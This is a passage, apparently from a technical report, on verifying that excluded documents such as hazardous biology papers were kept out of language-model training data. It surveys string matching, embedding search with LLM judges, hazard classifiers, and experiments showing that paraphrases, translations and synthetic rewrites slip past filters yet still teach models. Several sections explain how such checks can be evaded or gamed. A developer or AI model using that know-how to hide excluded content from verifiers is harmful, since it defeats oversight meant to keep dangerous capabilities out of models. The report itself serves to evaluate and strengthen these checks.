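The accuracy test used 100 pairs of a question and its rewrite, and 100 random pairs. Each method was scored by F1, which is 1 if the method catches every rewrite without a false alarm and 0 if it catches none. For MMLU, the table gives the range of scores across abstract algebra, sociology and US history.

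| Method | MMLU, reworded in English | MMLU, translated into Chinese | HumanEval, reworded in Python | HumanEval, translated into C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared run of 10 words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings alone (Multi-QA BERT) | 0.81–0.99 | 0–0.18 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Embeddings alone (Multilingual BERT) | 0.11–0.99 | 0.94–1.00 | not reported | not reported |
| LLM decontaminator | 0.94–0.97 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.995 | 0.97 |

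String matching scored 0 in the first row because the researchers had already redone the rewrites until it missed them. The zeros therefore don't measure how often it would miss a paraphrase that someone wrote for ordinary reasons. String matching also raised false alarms. Its F1 on exact copies of the US history questions was only 0.816, which implies about 45 false alarms in 100 random pairs if it caught all the copies.

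The decontaminator did well throughout, but the test was easier than a real search. Half the test pairs were rewrites, whereas almost no pairs in a real dataset are. The other half were random questions, which are easier to tell apart than questions about the same narrow topic. GPT-4 also checks only the top k matches from the embedding search, so it can't catch a rewrite outside them. If the embeddings can't handle Chinese, a Chinese translation may never reach GPT-4.

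When Yang and colleagues ran the decontaminator on public training sets, they found rewrites of test questions in all of the ones they list.

| Training set | Benchmark | Test questions with a match |
|---|---|---|
| The Stack (4 GB sample) | HumanEval | 31 of 164 (18.9%) |
| StarCoder-Data (2.4 GB sample) | HumanEval | 26 of 164 (15.9%) |
| CodeAlpaca | HumanEval | 21 of 164 (12.8%) |
| RedPajama (16 GB sample) | HumanEval | 14 of 164 (8.5%) |
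| MATHInstruct | MATH | 769 of 5,000 (15.4%) |
| MATH's own training set | MATH | 79 of 5,000 (1.6%) |
| FLAN (one subset) | MMLU | 76 of 14,042 (0.5%) |

Some of these matches are real paraphrases that appear unintentional. MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, has the test question "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" Its training set has "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" In FLAN, a question about the meat in a Reuben sandwich comes with a short passage that gives the answer to an MMLU question. The matches in CodeAlpaca suggest that a developer can also accidentally include rewrites by training on text written by another model.

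But the counts include contamination that string matching would have caught. In several of Yang and colleagues' printed examples from MATHInstruct, the test question appears word for word, followed by a request to write a program. The example from The Stack contains a HumanEval problem almost in full. So the percentages measure all the contamination in these datasets, not just what string matching would have missed. Spiesberger and colleagues' later search of the Olmo 3 data comes closer to measuring what string matching misses, since the Olmo team had already run a standard decontamination.

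Yang and colleagues also leave one kind of case undecided. In GSM-8K, a training question about Diane and a test question about Emil use different names and numbers, but both ask for the combined age of two other people and need the same steps. A model trained on the first might learn the method for the second. Whether that counts as contamination depends on whether the test is meant to measure the method. A verifier with a list of dangerous documents would have to make similar decisions about methods and facts.

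### Removing a text and retraining

The experiments so far added rewrites to the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) instead removed text from the training data and checked whether the model could still produce it.

They trained models with the GPT-2 design, from about 350 million to 2.8 billion weights, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave the model the first 25, and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights did this for 151,598 sequences. They then deleted those sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch on the rest.

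After only exact copies of the 50 tokens were deleted, the new model still completed about 40% of the sequences. Stricter filters slid a 50-token window over the data and deleted any window that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with any of the sequences. Even with the five-token filter, about 1% of the completions remained.

Liu and colleagues give three explanations for the completions that remained:

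- *Near-duplicates.* They searched the data for texts close to a random selection of the surviving sequences, and found near-duplicates of every one. A family-history website, for example, had the same paragraph on page after page with a different surname each time.
- *Shorter overlaps.* The training data still contained pieces of the sequence that were too short for the filter to catch.
- *Predictable patterns.* Some sequences were easy to continue without having seen them, such as a count in Roman numerals. These made up more of the remainder as the filters became stricter.

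They found no sign that the models had generated the missing text in a more creative way. The 40% therefore mostly reflects how much nearly identical text remains on the web after exact copies are deleted.

It also shows why no single value of n works. A large n misses near-duplicates, and a small one matches unrelated text. The 151,598 sequences came to about 7.6 million tokens, but the five-token filter deleted 31% of the training data, or roughly 10 billion tokens. A developer would be unlikely to agree to lose that much data to exclude a list of documents, and a verifier who used the same rule only to flag text for review would have to read all 10 billion tokens. The ten-token filter kept 98% of the data but let more completions through.

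Liu and colleagues conclude that n-gram overlap is a poor way to define whether a text was in the training data, and recommend that developers report other measures of overlap as well. They also show that someone can game the definition by fine-tuning a model to reproduce a text using data that shares no n-gram with that text.

### Does repeated training exaggerate the effect?

One could object that Yang and colleagues trained their model in an unrealistic way. They trained it on the MMLU rewrites 16 times with no other text mixed in, while ordinary training might include one paraphrase of a question among trillions of tokens.

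As a criticism of the scores, this seems right to me in substance but incomplete.

Yang and colleagues did not test one or two passes, so the score of 85.9 is best read as the result of intensive training on rewrites. Developers who checked their own models also found small effects. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the developers of GPT-3 and of Google's PaLM found mostly small differences between scores on clean and contaminated questions. For GPT-4, OpenAI flagged 39% of the questions on the LSAT, a law-school entrance exam, and excluding them raised the model's score from 161 to 167.

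However, these developers used string matching to decide which questions were clean. A question went into the clean group even if the model had trained on a paraphrase of it, which would raise that group's score and make contamination look harmless. The contaminated group also included questions that didn't belong there. Brown and colleagues flagged over 90% of DROP, a reading test, but the matching training documents contained only the passages, without the questions or answers.

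Some evidence comes from ordinary training. Lee and colleagues measured the perplexity of Transformer-XL, an older language model. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better, and it was 10.1 on test examples with a near-duplicate in the training data and 23.6 on examples without one. The models that Liu and colleagues retrained had no special fine-tuning either. But both results are about close copies, and neither shows what a model learns from training on a true paraphrase once or twice.

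The number of passes matters less to a verifier than to someone comparing benchmark scores. String matching misses the duck rewrite whether the model is trained on it once or 16 times, and a developer who wanted the model to learn the content could choose to repeat it. Repetition might even help the verifier, because a training transcript lists the data in order of use, and a small set of documents repeated 16 times would stand out.

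## Searching training data by meaning

The rewritten duck question passed every string-matching rule because it shared so little wording with the original. To catch such a rewrite, a verifier has to compare the content of the two texts. On a large dataset, the usual method is that of Yang and colleagues' LLM decontaminator. A program cuts the training data into passages and finds those whose embeddings are closest to each excluded document. A language model then judges whether each of those passages is a rewrite of the document.

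The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two vectors a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where ‖a‖ is the length of a, or √(a₁² + … + aₙ²). The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose an embedding model used only two numbers per text, and gave (3, 4) to the English sentence about Veldmoor's clock tower and (4, 3) to its French translation. Their similarity would be (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A soup recipe at (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0 to the English sentence.

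Similarity alone can't show whether one text is a rewrite of another, because texts on the same subject also get similar vectors. The copy of the Veldmoor sentence with the misprinted date might well score higher than the French version, and a sentence about another town's clock tower might score almost as high. The language model is there to tell these cases apart.

### A search of Olmo 3's training data

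Yang and colleagues searched fairly small samples, while Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 GB of text. Spiesberger's group chose Olmo 3 because its developers publish the training data. Their sample was a random 1% of the pretraining data, which is mostly web text, and all of the post-training data, the smaller datasets that teach the model to follow instructions. Embedding this text with a model of 8 billion weights took about two days on eight H100 graphics chips.

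They then looked for semantic duplicates of four benchmarks. For MBPP and CodeForces (competitive programming problems), they compared each problem with about 350 million passages and kept the most similar 0.1%. From these they took up to 100 passages per training dataset, either the closest or a random selection, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge each pair. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, and so did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. The closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems, so checking only that match would have missed most of the problems that had duplicates.

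The results also show that a verifier could not rely on similarity alone to identify duplicates. Below a similarity of about 0.35, fewer than 1% of pairs were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60–85% above 0.8. A cutoff at 0.8 would therefore still raise many false alarms and miss all the duplicates that scored lower. For ZebraLogic, most of the high-scoring matches other than the exact copies and a few semantic duplicates were easier puzzles of the same type.

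Spiesberger and colleagues also sorted 2,350 of the confirmed pairs by how the two texts were related.

| Relation of the training text to the test problem | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly verbatim | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Different programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Different human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Opposite problem with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
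| More general problem that includes this one | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Only the first four rows are rewrites in the ordinary sense, and they make up less than a third of the pairs for either benchmark. One MBPP problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its match is to find the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. The same algorithm solves both, but few regulators would call them the same document. The figures of 76% and 100% depend on this broad definition of a match.

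Translations were rare. One was a line of Python that sorts a dictionary by value, under a comment in Chinese. The counts don't show whether translations were rare because the data contained few of them or because the embedding model failed to place them close to the English originals.

The researchers also used the confirmed pairs to test developers' decontamination methods, counting how many pairs each method would have removed.

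| Method | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character rule | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's 13-word rule | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's own method | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's method | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash at 0.8, with a 13-gram check | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All methods tested, together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The comparison is slightly biased against string matching, because the Olmo team had already run a string-based filter that may have removed the easiest cases. Even so, the gap is very large. The researchers reviewed the decontamination methods of nine model releases, and only the Gemini 2.5 release mentions a check on meaning, without describing the method.

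### False alarms

Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand to measure how often the judge was wrong. The judge recognized at least 96% of the pairs they had labelled exact or equivalent. It did worse when the training problem contained the test problem as one part, missing 30.4% of these pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly marked up to 5.5% of non-duplicates as duplicates. These rates come from about 20 pairs in each category, judged ten times each, so two or three difficult pairs could account for the 5.5%.

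Even a false-positive rate of 5.5% is a serious problem when almost none of the pairs are rewrites. Suppose a verifier has 10 million candidate pairs, of which 1,000 are true rewrites. The judge finds about 960 of these, but it also flags 5.5% of the other 9,999,000 pairs. That adds about 550,000 false alarms, which makes too many flags for a team to read, and fewer than one flag in 500 is correct.

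One remedy is to have a judge look at the flagged pairs again. The table shows what would happen if every pass had the same error rates and errors were independent across passes.

| After | True rewrites still flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 960 | 549,945 | 0.2% |
| Second pass | 922 | 30,247 | 3% |
| Third pass | 885 | 1,664 | 35% |

Real passes would do worse, because language models often misclassify the same pairs. Spiesberger and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by using a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, for their second pass and giving it a different question, whether the training text supplied the algorithm needed for the test problem. The hand-checked error rates are for the first judge only.

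They also trained smaller, open models to imitate the judge's labels. The one for CodeForces wrongly flagged 3 of 384 non-duplicates, or 0.8%, but missed 16% of the duplicates. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 78,000 of the same 10 million pairs. These errors are disagreements with the first judge, which also makes mistakes.

All of these error rates are for programming problems, where "the same content" has a fairly clear meaning. A verifier with a list of biology papers would need to write new instructions for the judge and measure the judge's errors again. Long papers would also be harder to check, because the search compares passages of at most 2,048 tokens and a rewrite might spread one paper's content over many of them.

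### Do the duplicates change the model?

A duplicate in the training data matters only if the model learns from it. To find out whether it does, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of each benchmark's questions, then tested it on the originals of both halves. The numbers below are percentages of correct answers. Where there are two, the first is for the half whose duplicates the model had seen and the second is for the other half.

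| Training data | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 / 87.3 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 / 86.0–87.9 | 28.0–39.2 / 28.4–36.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 |
| Most similar texts that are not duplicates | 65.3–68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |

On MuSR, rewrites worked as well as exact copies, with a gain of about 20 points. On ZebraLogic, paraphrased puzzles raised the score on the seen half by only about 2 points. When the researchers also shuffled the clues and replaced the categories, for example swapping colours for shapes, the score fell by more than 8 points on both halves. They suggest that the puzzles and worked solutions had become too different from the test. The ZebraLogic results are also hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on exact copies of about half the puzzles.

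The ZebraLogic result also shows a problem with defining a semantic duplicate as a text that suffices to teach the model to solve the test item. The rewrites had the same logic as the originals, but the model gained little or nothing from them. A judge's verdict that two texts are equivalent is therefore a fallible prediction that training on one will teach the model to solve the other.

The last row of the table is some evidence that the gains didn't come from the topic alone. This evidence is weaker for MuSR than it looks, because even the most similar texts in the searched data weren't very similar to the MuSR questions, with no similarity above about 0.4.

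In a second experiment, the researchers tried to use duplicates at a realistic rate. For MBPP, 40% of the passages in the top 0.1% were duplicates, so about 4 in every 10,000 training texts duplicated any given problem. To apply this rate to MuSR, they replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with duplicates, four for each of 125 questions. The table gives accuracy after ten passes through the data.

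| Model | Seen half, clean data | Seen half, with duplicates | Unseen half, clean data | Unseen half, with duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 52.5 | 69.4 | 51.0 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.4 | 73.6 | 59.0 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 62.3 | 77.6 | 63.3 | 74.7 |

The duplicates raised scores on the unseen half of the questions by 10 to 11 points in all three models. The gain is less certain for Olmo 3. It showed no difference after five passes, and the later gap arose partly because the model trained on clean data got worse.

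The rate described as "realistic" applies to each test question separately, so duplicates made up 5% of the data in this experiment. If the same rate held for all 257 problems in MBPP's test set, and no text duplicated more than one of them, about a tenth of the training data would be MBPP duplicates. That share might be possible in a dataset full of programming exercises, but it is hard to believe for web text in general, and even harder for rewrites of a specialist paper.

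### Classifiers for hazardous subjects

A pairwise search needs a list of excluded documents. If the developer has promised to leave out a whole subject, the verifier can instead use a classifier that estimates whether each text belongs to that subject, without comparing it to other documents. In principle, this makes a paraphrase no harder to catch than an original.

*Deep Ignorance*, for example, filters documents with a list of terms, then runs a classifier on the documents that the list flags. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract the terms, and kept 6,178 that were relevant to biological risk and not too common in other biology papers. The classifier is a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. It reads a long document in chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores above a threshold.

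The list of terms caught 98% of the target documents in a test set. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that were on target, was 58%, and it fell to 44% when the researchers added web pages that the list had already flagged. The classifier is meant to remove these false alarms. In the data for the final phase of training, the list alone removed 9.36% of documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96% at the very low threshold the researchers chose, and to 2.02% at a more usual threshold of 0.5. Running the filter on all the data took less than 1% of the training compute.

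This project's test data also included rewrites, but the researchers don't report a separate score for them. Because the labelled papers were nearly all in the style of scientific journals, the researchers had a small language model rewrite each target paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article. They put these versions in both the training and the test data, keeping all versions of a paper in the same set. The test set had 10,809 target documents, of which 7,338 were rewrites. The list of terms missed 1.8% of the target documents, or about 193, so even if all of those were rewrites, it caught at least 97% of the rewrites.

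That is encouraging, but these rewrites were easy to detect because a lecture about a virus still uses the virus's name and most of the technical vocabulary. The result is little evidence of how well the search would find accounts written for a general reader, and it doesn't cover translations because both the list and the web data were in English.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe similar work at Anthropic on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six kinds of classifier:

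- a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples;
- a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written rules about what counts as harmful;
- a "canary" model fine-tuned on harmful documents, which flags any text that it predicts much better than an ordinary model does;
- the same comparison with a model that has harmful documents in its prompt;
- a simple statistical classifier based on pairs of neighbouring words;
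- a search for the names of particular hazardous things.

The canary method is the most unusual because it measures whether knowledge of harmful documents makes a text easier to predict, rather than what the text is about. That knowledge could also make a paraphrase of a harmful document easier to predict, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they had language models write answers to hazardous questions and answers to ordinary questions in chemistry and biology. On these, the prompted model scored an F1 of 0.96 and the fine-tuned one 0.94. But when they used the prompted model to recheck the texts that the fine-tuned one had flagged, the filter stopped working, and the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions. They suggest that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. For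 a verifier, this is a warning that error rates measured on convenient examples may not hold for real training data, and that a second check can remove true hits as well as false alarms.

### Effects of filtering, and of what the filter misses

Chen and colleagues used the fine-tuned classifier alone for their final filter. Filtering lowered the model's accuracy on hazardous multiple-choice questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. The 2.9-point drop is a third of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point advantage over guessing. That advantage was small, so the experiment had little room to show a larger effect.

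O'Brien and colleagues found a larger effect. On questions they had selected to be hard to guess, accuracy fell from 43% to between 34% and 37%, depending on the version of the filter. In a harder format, where the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, accuracy fell from 36% to about 25%, the level expected from guessing.

In another experiment, the researchers had Claude rewrite the target papers with false information, then trained filtered models on the result, hoping to confuse them. The models' scores often went up instead. The researchers suspect that the false papers taught the models enough about the subject to guess better. A higher score after training on a rewrite therefore doesn't prove that the rewrite preserved the facts.

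Filtering whole documents is also rather coarse. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 picked up some French from short quotations in English pages. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens. An unfiltered model would need about 30 times less compute to predict medical text as well as a model trained with document filtering, and more than 7,000 times less to match one trained with token filtering. Both ratios grew with model size. This is a reason for verifiers to check passages as well as whole documents, because a few paragraphs of excluded content in a long page of permitted text can go undetected when only the whole document is scored.

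Every classifier misses something, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. Rathi and Radford report that even a poor classifier can work well if the developer sets it to flag more text and accepts losing harmless material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that steers knowledge of a subject into designated weights. It reports that in an artificial two-language test, very little information leaked into the other weights from target texts that the labelling had missed.

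*DETER* (2026) is less reassuring. It also uses medicine as a stand-in, with models of up to about 1 billion weights. Its largest filtered model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model after training on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about the length of a novel. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still performed worse than unfiltered ones after 300 million tokens of biology text.

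The two results may not conflict. A model can get better at predicting medical papers just by learning their style and vocabulary, which wouldn't help it much with factual questions. The models, subjects and filters also differed. Both experiments gave the text to a finished model in concentrated form, whereas a document that a filter misses is mixed in with billions of others. It still isn't safe to assume that a small collection of missed rewrites is harmless.

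### Which text to check, and what access it takes

All of these checks have to run on the final text used for training. A developer might filter web pages for dangerous biology and then have a language model rewrite the remaining pages as textbook prose or questions and answers. The rewriting model may add information from its own training that wasn't on the page, and the earlier filter can't catch it.

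In a harmless example from the MuSR experiments, Spiesberger and colleagues had another model write out the reasoning for each answer before they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the questions. Olmo 3's score on MuSR rose to 87.1% with reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5 and to 82.5% with reasoning by the weaker GPT-4.1 mini. The questions were the same, so the difference came from the added reasoning.

The hashes in a training transcript should cover the final text. A certificate that a developer ran a published filter, like the preprocessing reports that Chantasantitam and colleagues describe, is worth less if the developer rewrote the text afterwards. In one version of Rathi and Radford's method, the medical tokens stay in the dataset, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Anyone searching that dataset would find medical text throughout, and would need the record of which tokens the training program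 skipped.

A verifier cannot search by meaning with hashes alone, because the embedding model and the judge both need readable text. The verifier must either receive the data or run both models somewhere that the two sides trust, such as the isolated cluster that Shavit proposes. Spiesberger and colleagues could use Google's models because Olmo's data is public, but a verifier could hardly send a developer's confidential data to a competitor, or a list of dangerous biology papers to anyone. Small open judges like the ones Spiesberger and colleagues trained would be more practical.

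The larger the model under inspection, the smaller the search is relative to the compute used to train it. The Olmo search used about 400 GPU-hours for roughly 1% of the data, so embedding all of it would take around 40,000. As a rule, running a model takes a third as much compute as training it, so the full search would take about a third of the compute needed to train a model as small as the embedding model. For a model a hundred times larger, trained on the same data, the share would be well under 1%.

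Searching only a sample would take less compute and would be enough to estimate how common duplicates are, but not to show that a particular document is absent. If a dataset contained 50 rewrites of an excluded paper, a random 1% sample would miss all of them about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605).

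## What models learn from paraphrased and translated text

Someone who paraphrases or translates a document works from the source, so the rewrite can in principle keep everything in it. That doesn't determine how much a model can use after training on the rewrite. In several experiments, models learned facts better from a few differently worded versions than from one version repeated many times. A set of rewrites might therefore teach a model more than the excluded original would.

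### One wording and many

The clearest evidence comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), which used biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. A program wrote each biography in six sentences, one per fact, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, and then tested it on the same kinds of questions about the other half.

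| Biographies in the training data | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One per person, facts always in the same order | 9.7% |
| One per person, facts in random order | 4.4% |
| One wording per person, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings per person, facts always in the same order | 41% |
| Five wordings per person, in random order | 96.6% |

The model in the first row had read each biography 540 times and could predict the first word or word-piece of each fact more than 99% of the time, but it answered only 9.7% of questions about the biographies correctly. Most of those correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the person's name in the text. A model more than five times as large did no better after reading each biography 1,350 times.

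To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the facts out of the model's internal state at different points in a biography. With one wording per person, a classifier could identify the employer only 2% of the time until just before it appeared in the text, when accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently linked the employer to all the preceding text. With five shuffled wordings, the classifiers could read nearly all six facts as soon as the model had processed the person's name.

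The sentence about Veldmoor's clock tower has the same weakness. Training a model only on "The clockmaker Ilse Tarn built the clock tower of Veldmoor in 1742" teaches it to predict the tower from the builder, but not the builder from the tower. A model trained on "A is B" often can't produce "B is A", a failure researchers call the reversal curse. The paraphrase in the earlier table mentions the salt tax and the tower before it names Tarn, so it also trains the model to predict the builder from the tower.

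Reciting a text, answering a direct question about it and reasoning with the answer are therefore three different abilities. Allen-Zhu and Li measured the first two, and a companion paper, Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), studies the third, called "knowledge manipulation". *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses the same kind of invented biographies and also treats variation in the text as crucial for real knowledge rather than memorization.

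Two other results from the biographies make it unsafe to assume that an excluded document does little harm if it appears in only one wording. When the researchers mixed the questions about half of the people into the original training data instead of saving them for fine-tuning, the model answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half correctly, even with one biography per person. And when only some of the people had varied biographies, accuracy also rose for the rest. Ordinary training data contains a lot of question-and-answer text and many varied accounts of well-known subjects, which could teach a model to extract facts it has read in only one form. However, the proportions matter, and four-fifths of the entries in the mixed experiment were questions and answers, far more than in normal training data.

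A model that can recite a text but can't answer questions about it may be more useful than its test score suggests, because someone could have it recite the passage, then put the passage in a new prompt and ask about it.

### Learning from a small collection

Invented biographies are short and regular. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) used source texts that were closer to a list of excluded documents. (This is a different group from the one that reworded the question about Janet's ducks.) They used 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens, with 4,609 multiple-choice questions about them. They wanted Meta's Llama 3 8B to answer the questions without seeing the texts.

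Training further on the original texts made the model slightly worse, even though the researchers had tuned the number of passes and mixed in ordinary web text. They then had GPT-4 paraphrase the texts repeatedly, using three different instructions. This scaled poorly, and they stopped at 38 million tokens. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which later described the experiment, also reports that the value of additional paraphrases decreases quickly.

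The paper's own method, EntiGraph, worked better. It used GPT-4 to list the people, places and ideas in each text and then write new passages about how pairs and triples of them were related in that text. This expanded 1.3 million tokens to 455 million.

| Model | Access to the texts during the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 39.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on the EntiGraph text | None | 56.2% |
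| Llama 3 8B | Passages found by a search program | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on the EntiGraph text | Passages found by a search program | 62.6% |
| GPT-4 | None | 51.3% |
| GPT-4 | The whole source text | 86.1% |

Guessing would give a score of 25%. Training on the synthetic text raised the model's score by 16.7 percentage points, about 80% of the gain from including the right passages in its prompt. This moved much of the knowledge into the model's weights, but it took 350 tokens of synthetic text for every token of the original.

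Yang, Band and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model to explain how rewriting can help even though it adds no new facts. In it, the source is a set of links between things, and a language model stores exactly the links it has read. Suppose a source contains three links: Tarn to the tower, the tower to Veldmoor, and Veldmoor to the salt tax. Four things make 12 ordered pairs, so a language model trained on the source stores 3 of the 12. At each step, the rewriter picks a pair at random. If a chain of links connects them, it writes a passage linking the first thing to everything along the chain. Picking Tarn and the salt tax adds two new links, from Tarn to Veldmoor and from Tarn to the tax. The only link left to find is then from the tower to the tax.

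In general, the expected share of links known after t steps has the form

accuracy ≈ p + C(1 − Σ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ),

where p is the share of pairs that the source links directly, C is the further share that a reader could deduce from it, aₖ is the chance that one step adds a link of type k, and μ(k) is the share of the deducible links that are of that type. In the Veldmoor example, p and C are both 3/12. The known share rises from 25% to about 43% after 12 steps and 48% after 24, and it can never pass 50%, because no chain runs backwards from the tax to Tarn. A curve of this shape fitted the measured accuracies closely.

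This creates a problem for the search by meaning. A passage about Tarn and the salt tax may not be a semantic duplicate of any source passage, because the source never discusses the two together. A judge that compares passages in pairs could reasonably clear every synthetic passage, even though each one covers a small part of the source's content and the model combines those parts during training.

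However, because so much text is needed, a verifier can more easily detect a developer's attempt to hide it. When Choi and colleagues retrained segments of a GPT-2 run, they detected an undeclared addition of about 25 million tokens. The 1.3 million tokens of original text would be about a twentieth of that and might be indistinguishable from noise, but 455 million tokens would almost fill one of their segments.

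The trained model could also do more than pick answers. After instruction tuning, it drew on one of the articles to answer a general question about how dentistry had changed in the United States, though the question didn't mention the article. It also compared an author's views across two articles, although no synthetic passage had covered both. These are selected examples, and the researchers call the second one artificial. In a broader test, models wrote summaries of articles from memory. When asked for more detail, the EntiGraph model included more of an article's main points with only a small rise in false claims, while a model trained on the original texts mostly added false claims.

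### What a rewrite loses and adds

Rewriters also make mistakes. When Allen-Zhu and Li had a Llama model write more natural biographies from the six facts, they discarded any that left out a fact and tried again. The model also added details that were not among the facts. One printed example describes the person as an avid reader who loves travelling. A developer who rewrites billions of documents is unlikely to check each one this carefully.

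Even faithful paraphrases don't always help. Yang, Band and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training Llama 2 models on paraphrased Wikipedia articles brought no consistent improvement. The questions in the EntiGraph experiment were mostly about stories and journalism. None of these experiments measured how much of a technical document's detail survives rewriting.

### Rewriting as a routine step

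Allen-Zhu and Li recommended that developers rewrite rare but important documents before training, and pointed out that the rewriting model can be small because it doesn't need to have learned the facts. Developers now do this on a large scale.

*Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, 2024) gave an early demonstration with a method called WRAP. An ordinary chat model paraphrases web pages in a given style, such as that of Wikipedia or a list of questions and answers, and a new model trains on both the paraphrases and the originals. On C4, a large and messy collection of web text, WRAP sped up training about threefold. *RePro* (2025) describes a system that paraphrased 72 billion tokens up to 2.9 times faster than WRAP and up to 87 times faster than ReWire, another rewriting method. The model trained with these paraphrases did better in all five categories of task than one that used the same total computation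 for four passes through the best 28.8 billion tokens of the original text.

The developers of Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compared training on reworded text with repeated training on the original. According to *Work Agents* (2026), they rewrote knowledge-rich passages in several styles and from several perspectives. An early version of the model scored 28.94% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, after training once on each of ten rewordings, and 23.76% after training ten times on the original text.

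The five-point gain is much smaller than the jump from 9.7% to 96.6% in the biography experiment. One likely reason is that the web already describes most SimpleQA facts in several ways, so ten more versions add little variety, whereas the invented people had no other sources. A fact from an obscure specialist paper probably falls between these two cases.

Because developers routinely rewrite training text, a dataset full of paraphrases is no sign that a developer is hiding anything. But if a filter misses a paper that should have been excluded, and the pipeline rewrites everything that passes the filter, it could turn the paper into ten versions without anyone intending it. Models seem to learn best from text repeated in varied wording like this, and a search for the paper's wording might find only the original, if the developer kept it.

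### Translations of test questions

In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained two open models on translated test questions and then tested them on the English originals. They used MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and MathQA (mathematical word problems), each in seven languages. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 8B in percent.

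| Added training data | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 60.8 | 42.0 |
| English originals | 98.0 | 91.6 | 97.8 |
| Spanish | 80.6 | 73.3 | 94.0 |
| Italian | 79.9 | 79.9 | 93.1 |
| French | 79.2 | 74.9 | 95.1 |
| German | 65.3 | 61.2 | 88.2 |
| Chinese | 71.1 | 56.2 | 86.6 |
| Japanese | 66.2 | 66.3 | 84.1 |
| Korean | 68.1 | 46.2 | 81.7 |

The content carried over between languages, but unevenly. On MMLU, training on Spanish questions produced about half the gain that English questions did, and German questions produced only 4% of it. On MathQA, every language produced at least 70% of the English gain, perhaps because numbers look the same in translation. Training on Korean and Chinese versions of ARC-Challenge lowered the score. Yao and colleagues translated the questions with Llama 3 8B and suspect that poor translations caused some of the instability.

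They also conclude that European languages carry over to English better than Asian ones, possibly because they share more word-pieces with it. The German results don't fit this conclusion well, and in their other model, Qwen1.5 7B, Chinese worked best on ARC-Challenge. Their experiment, like the one with Janet's ducks, had no comparison model trained on similar questions from outside the tests, so practice with the format may explain part of the gain.

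The biography experiment offers weaker evidence on the same point. Allen-Zhu and Li mention in a footnote that using French translations for variety raised accuracy to about 40%, compared with 96.6% for reworded and shuffled English, but they give no details of the set-up.

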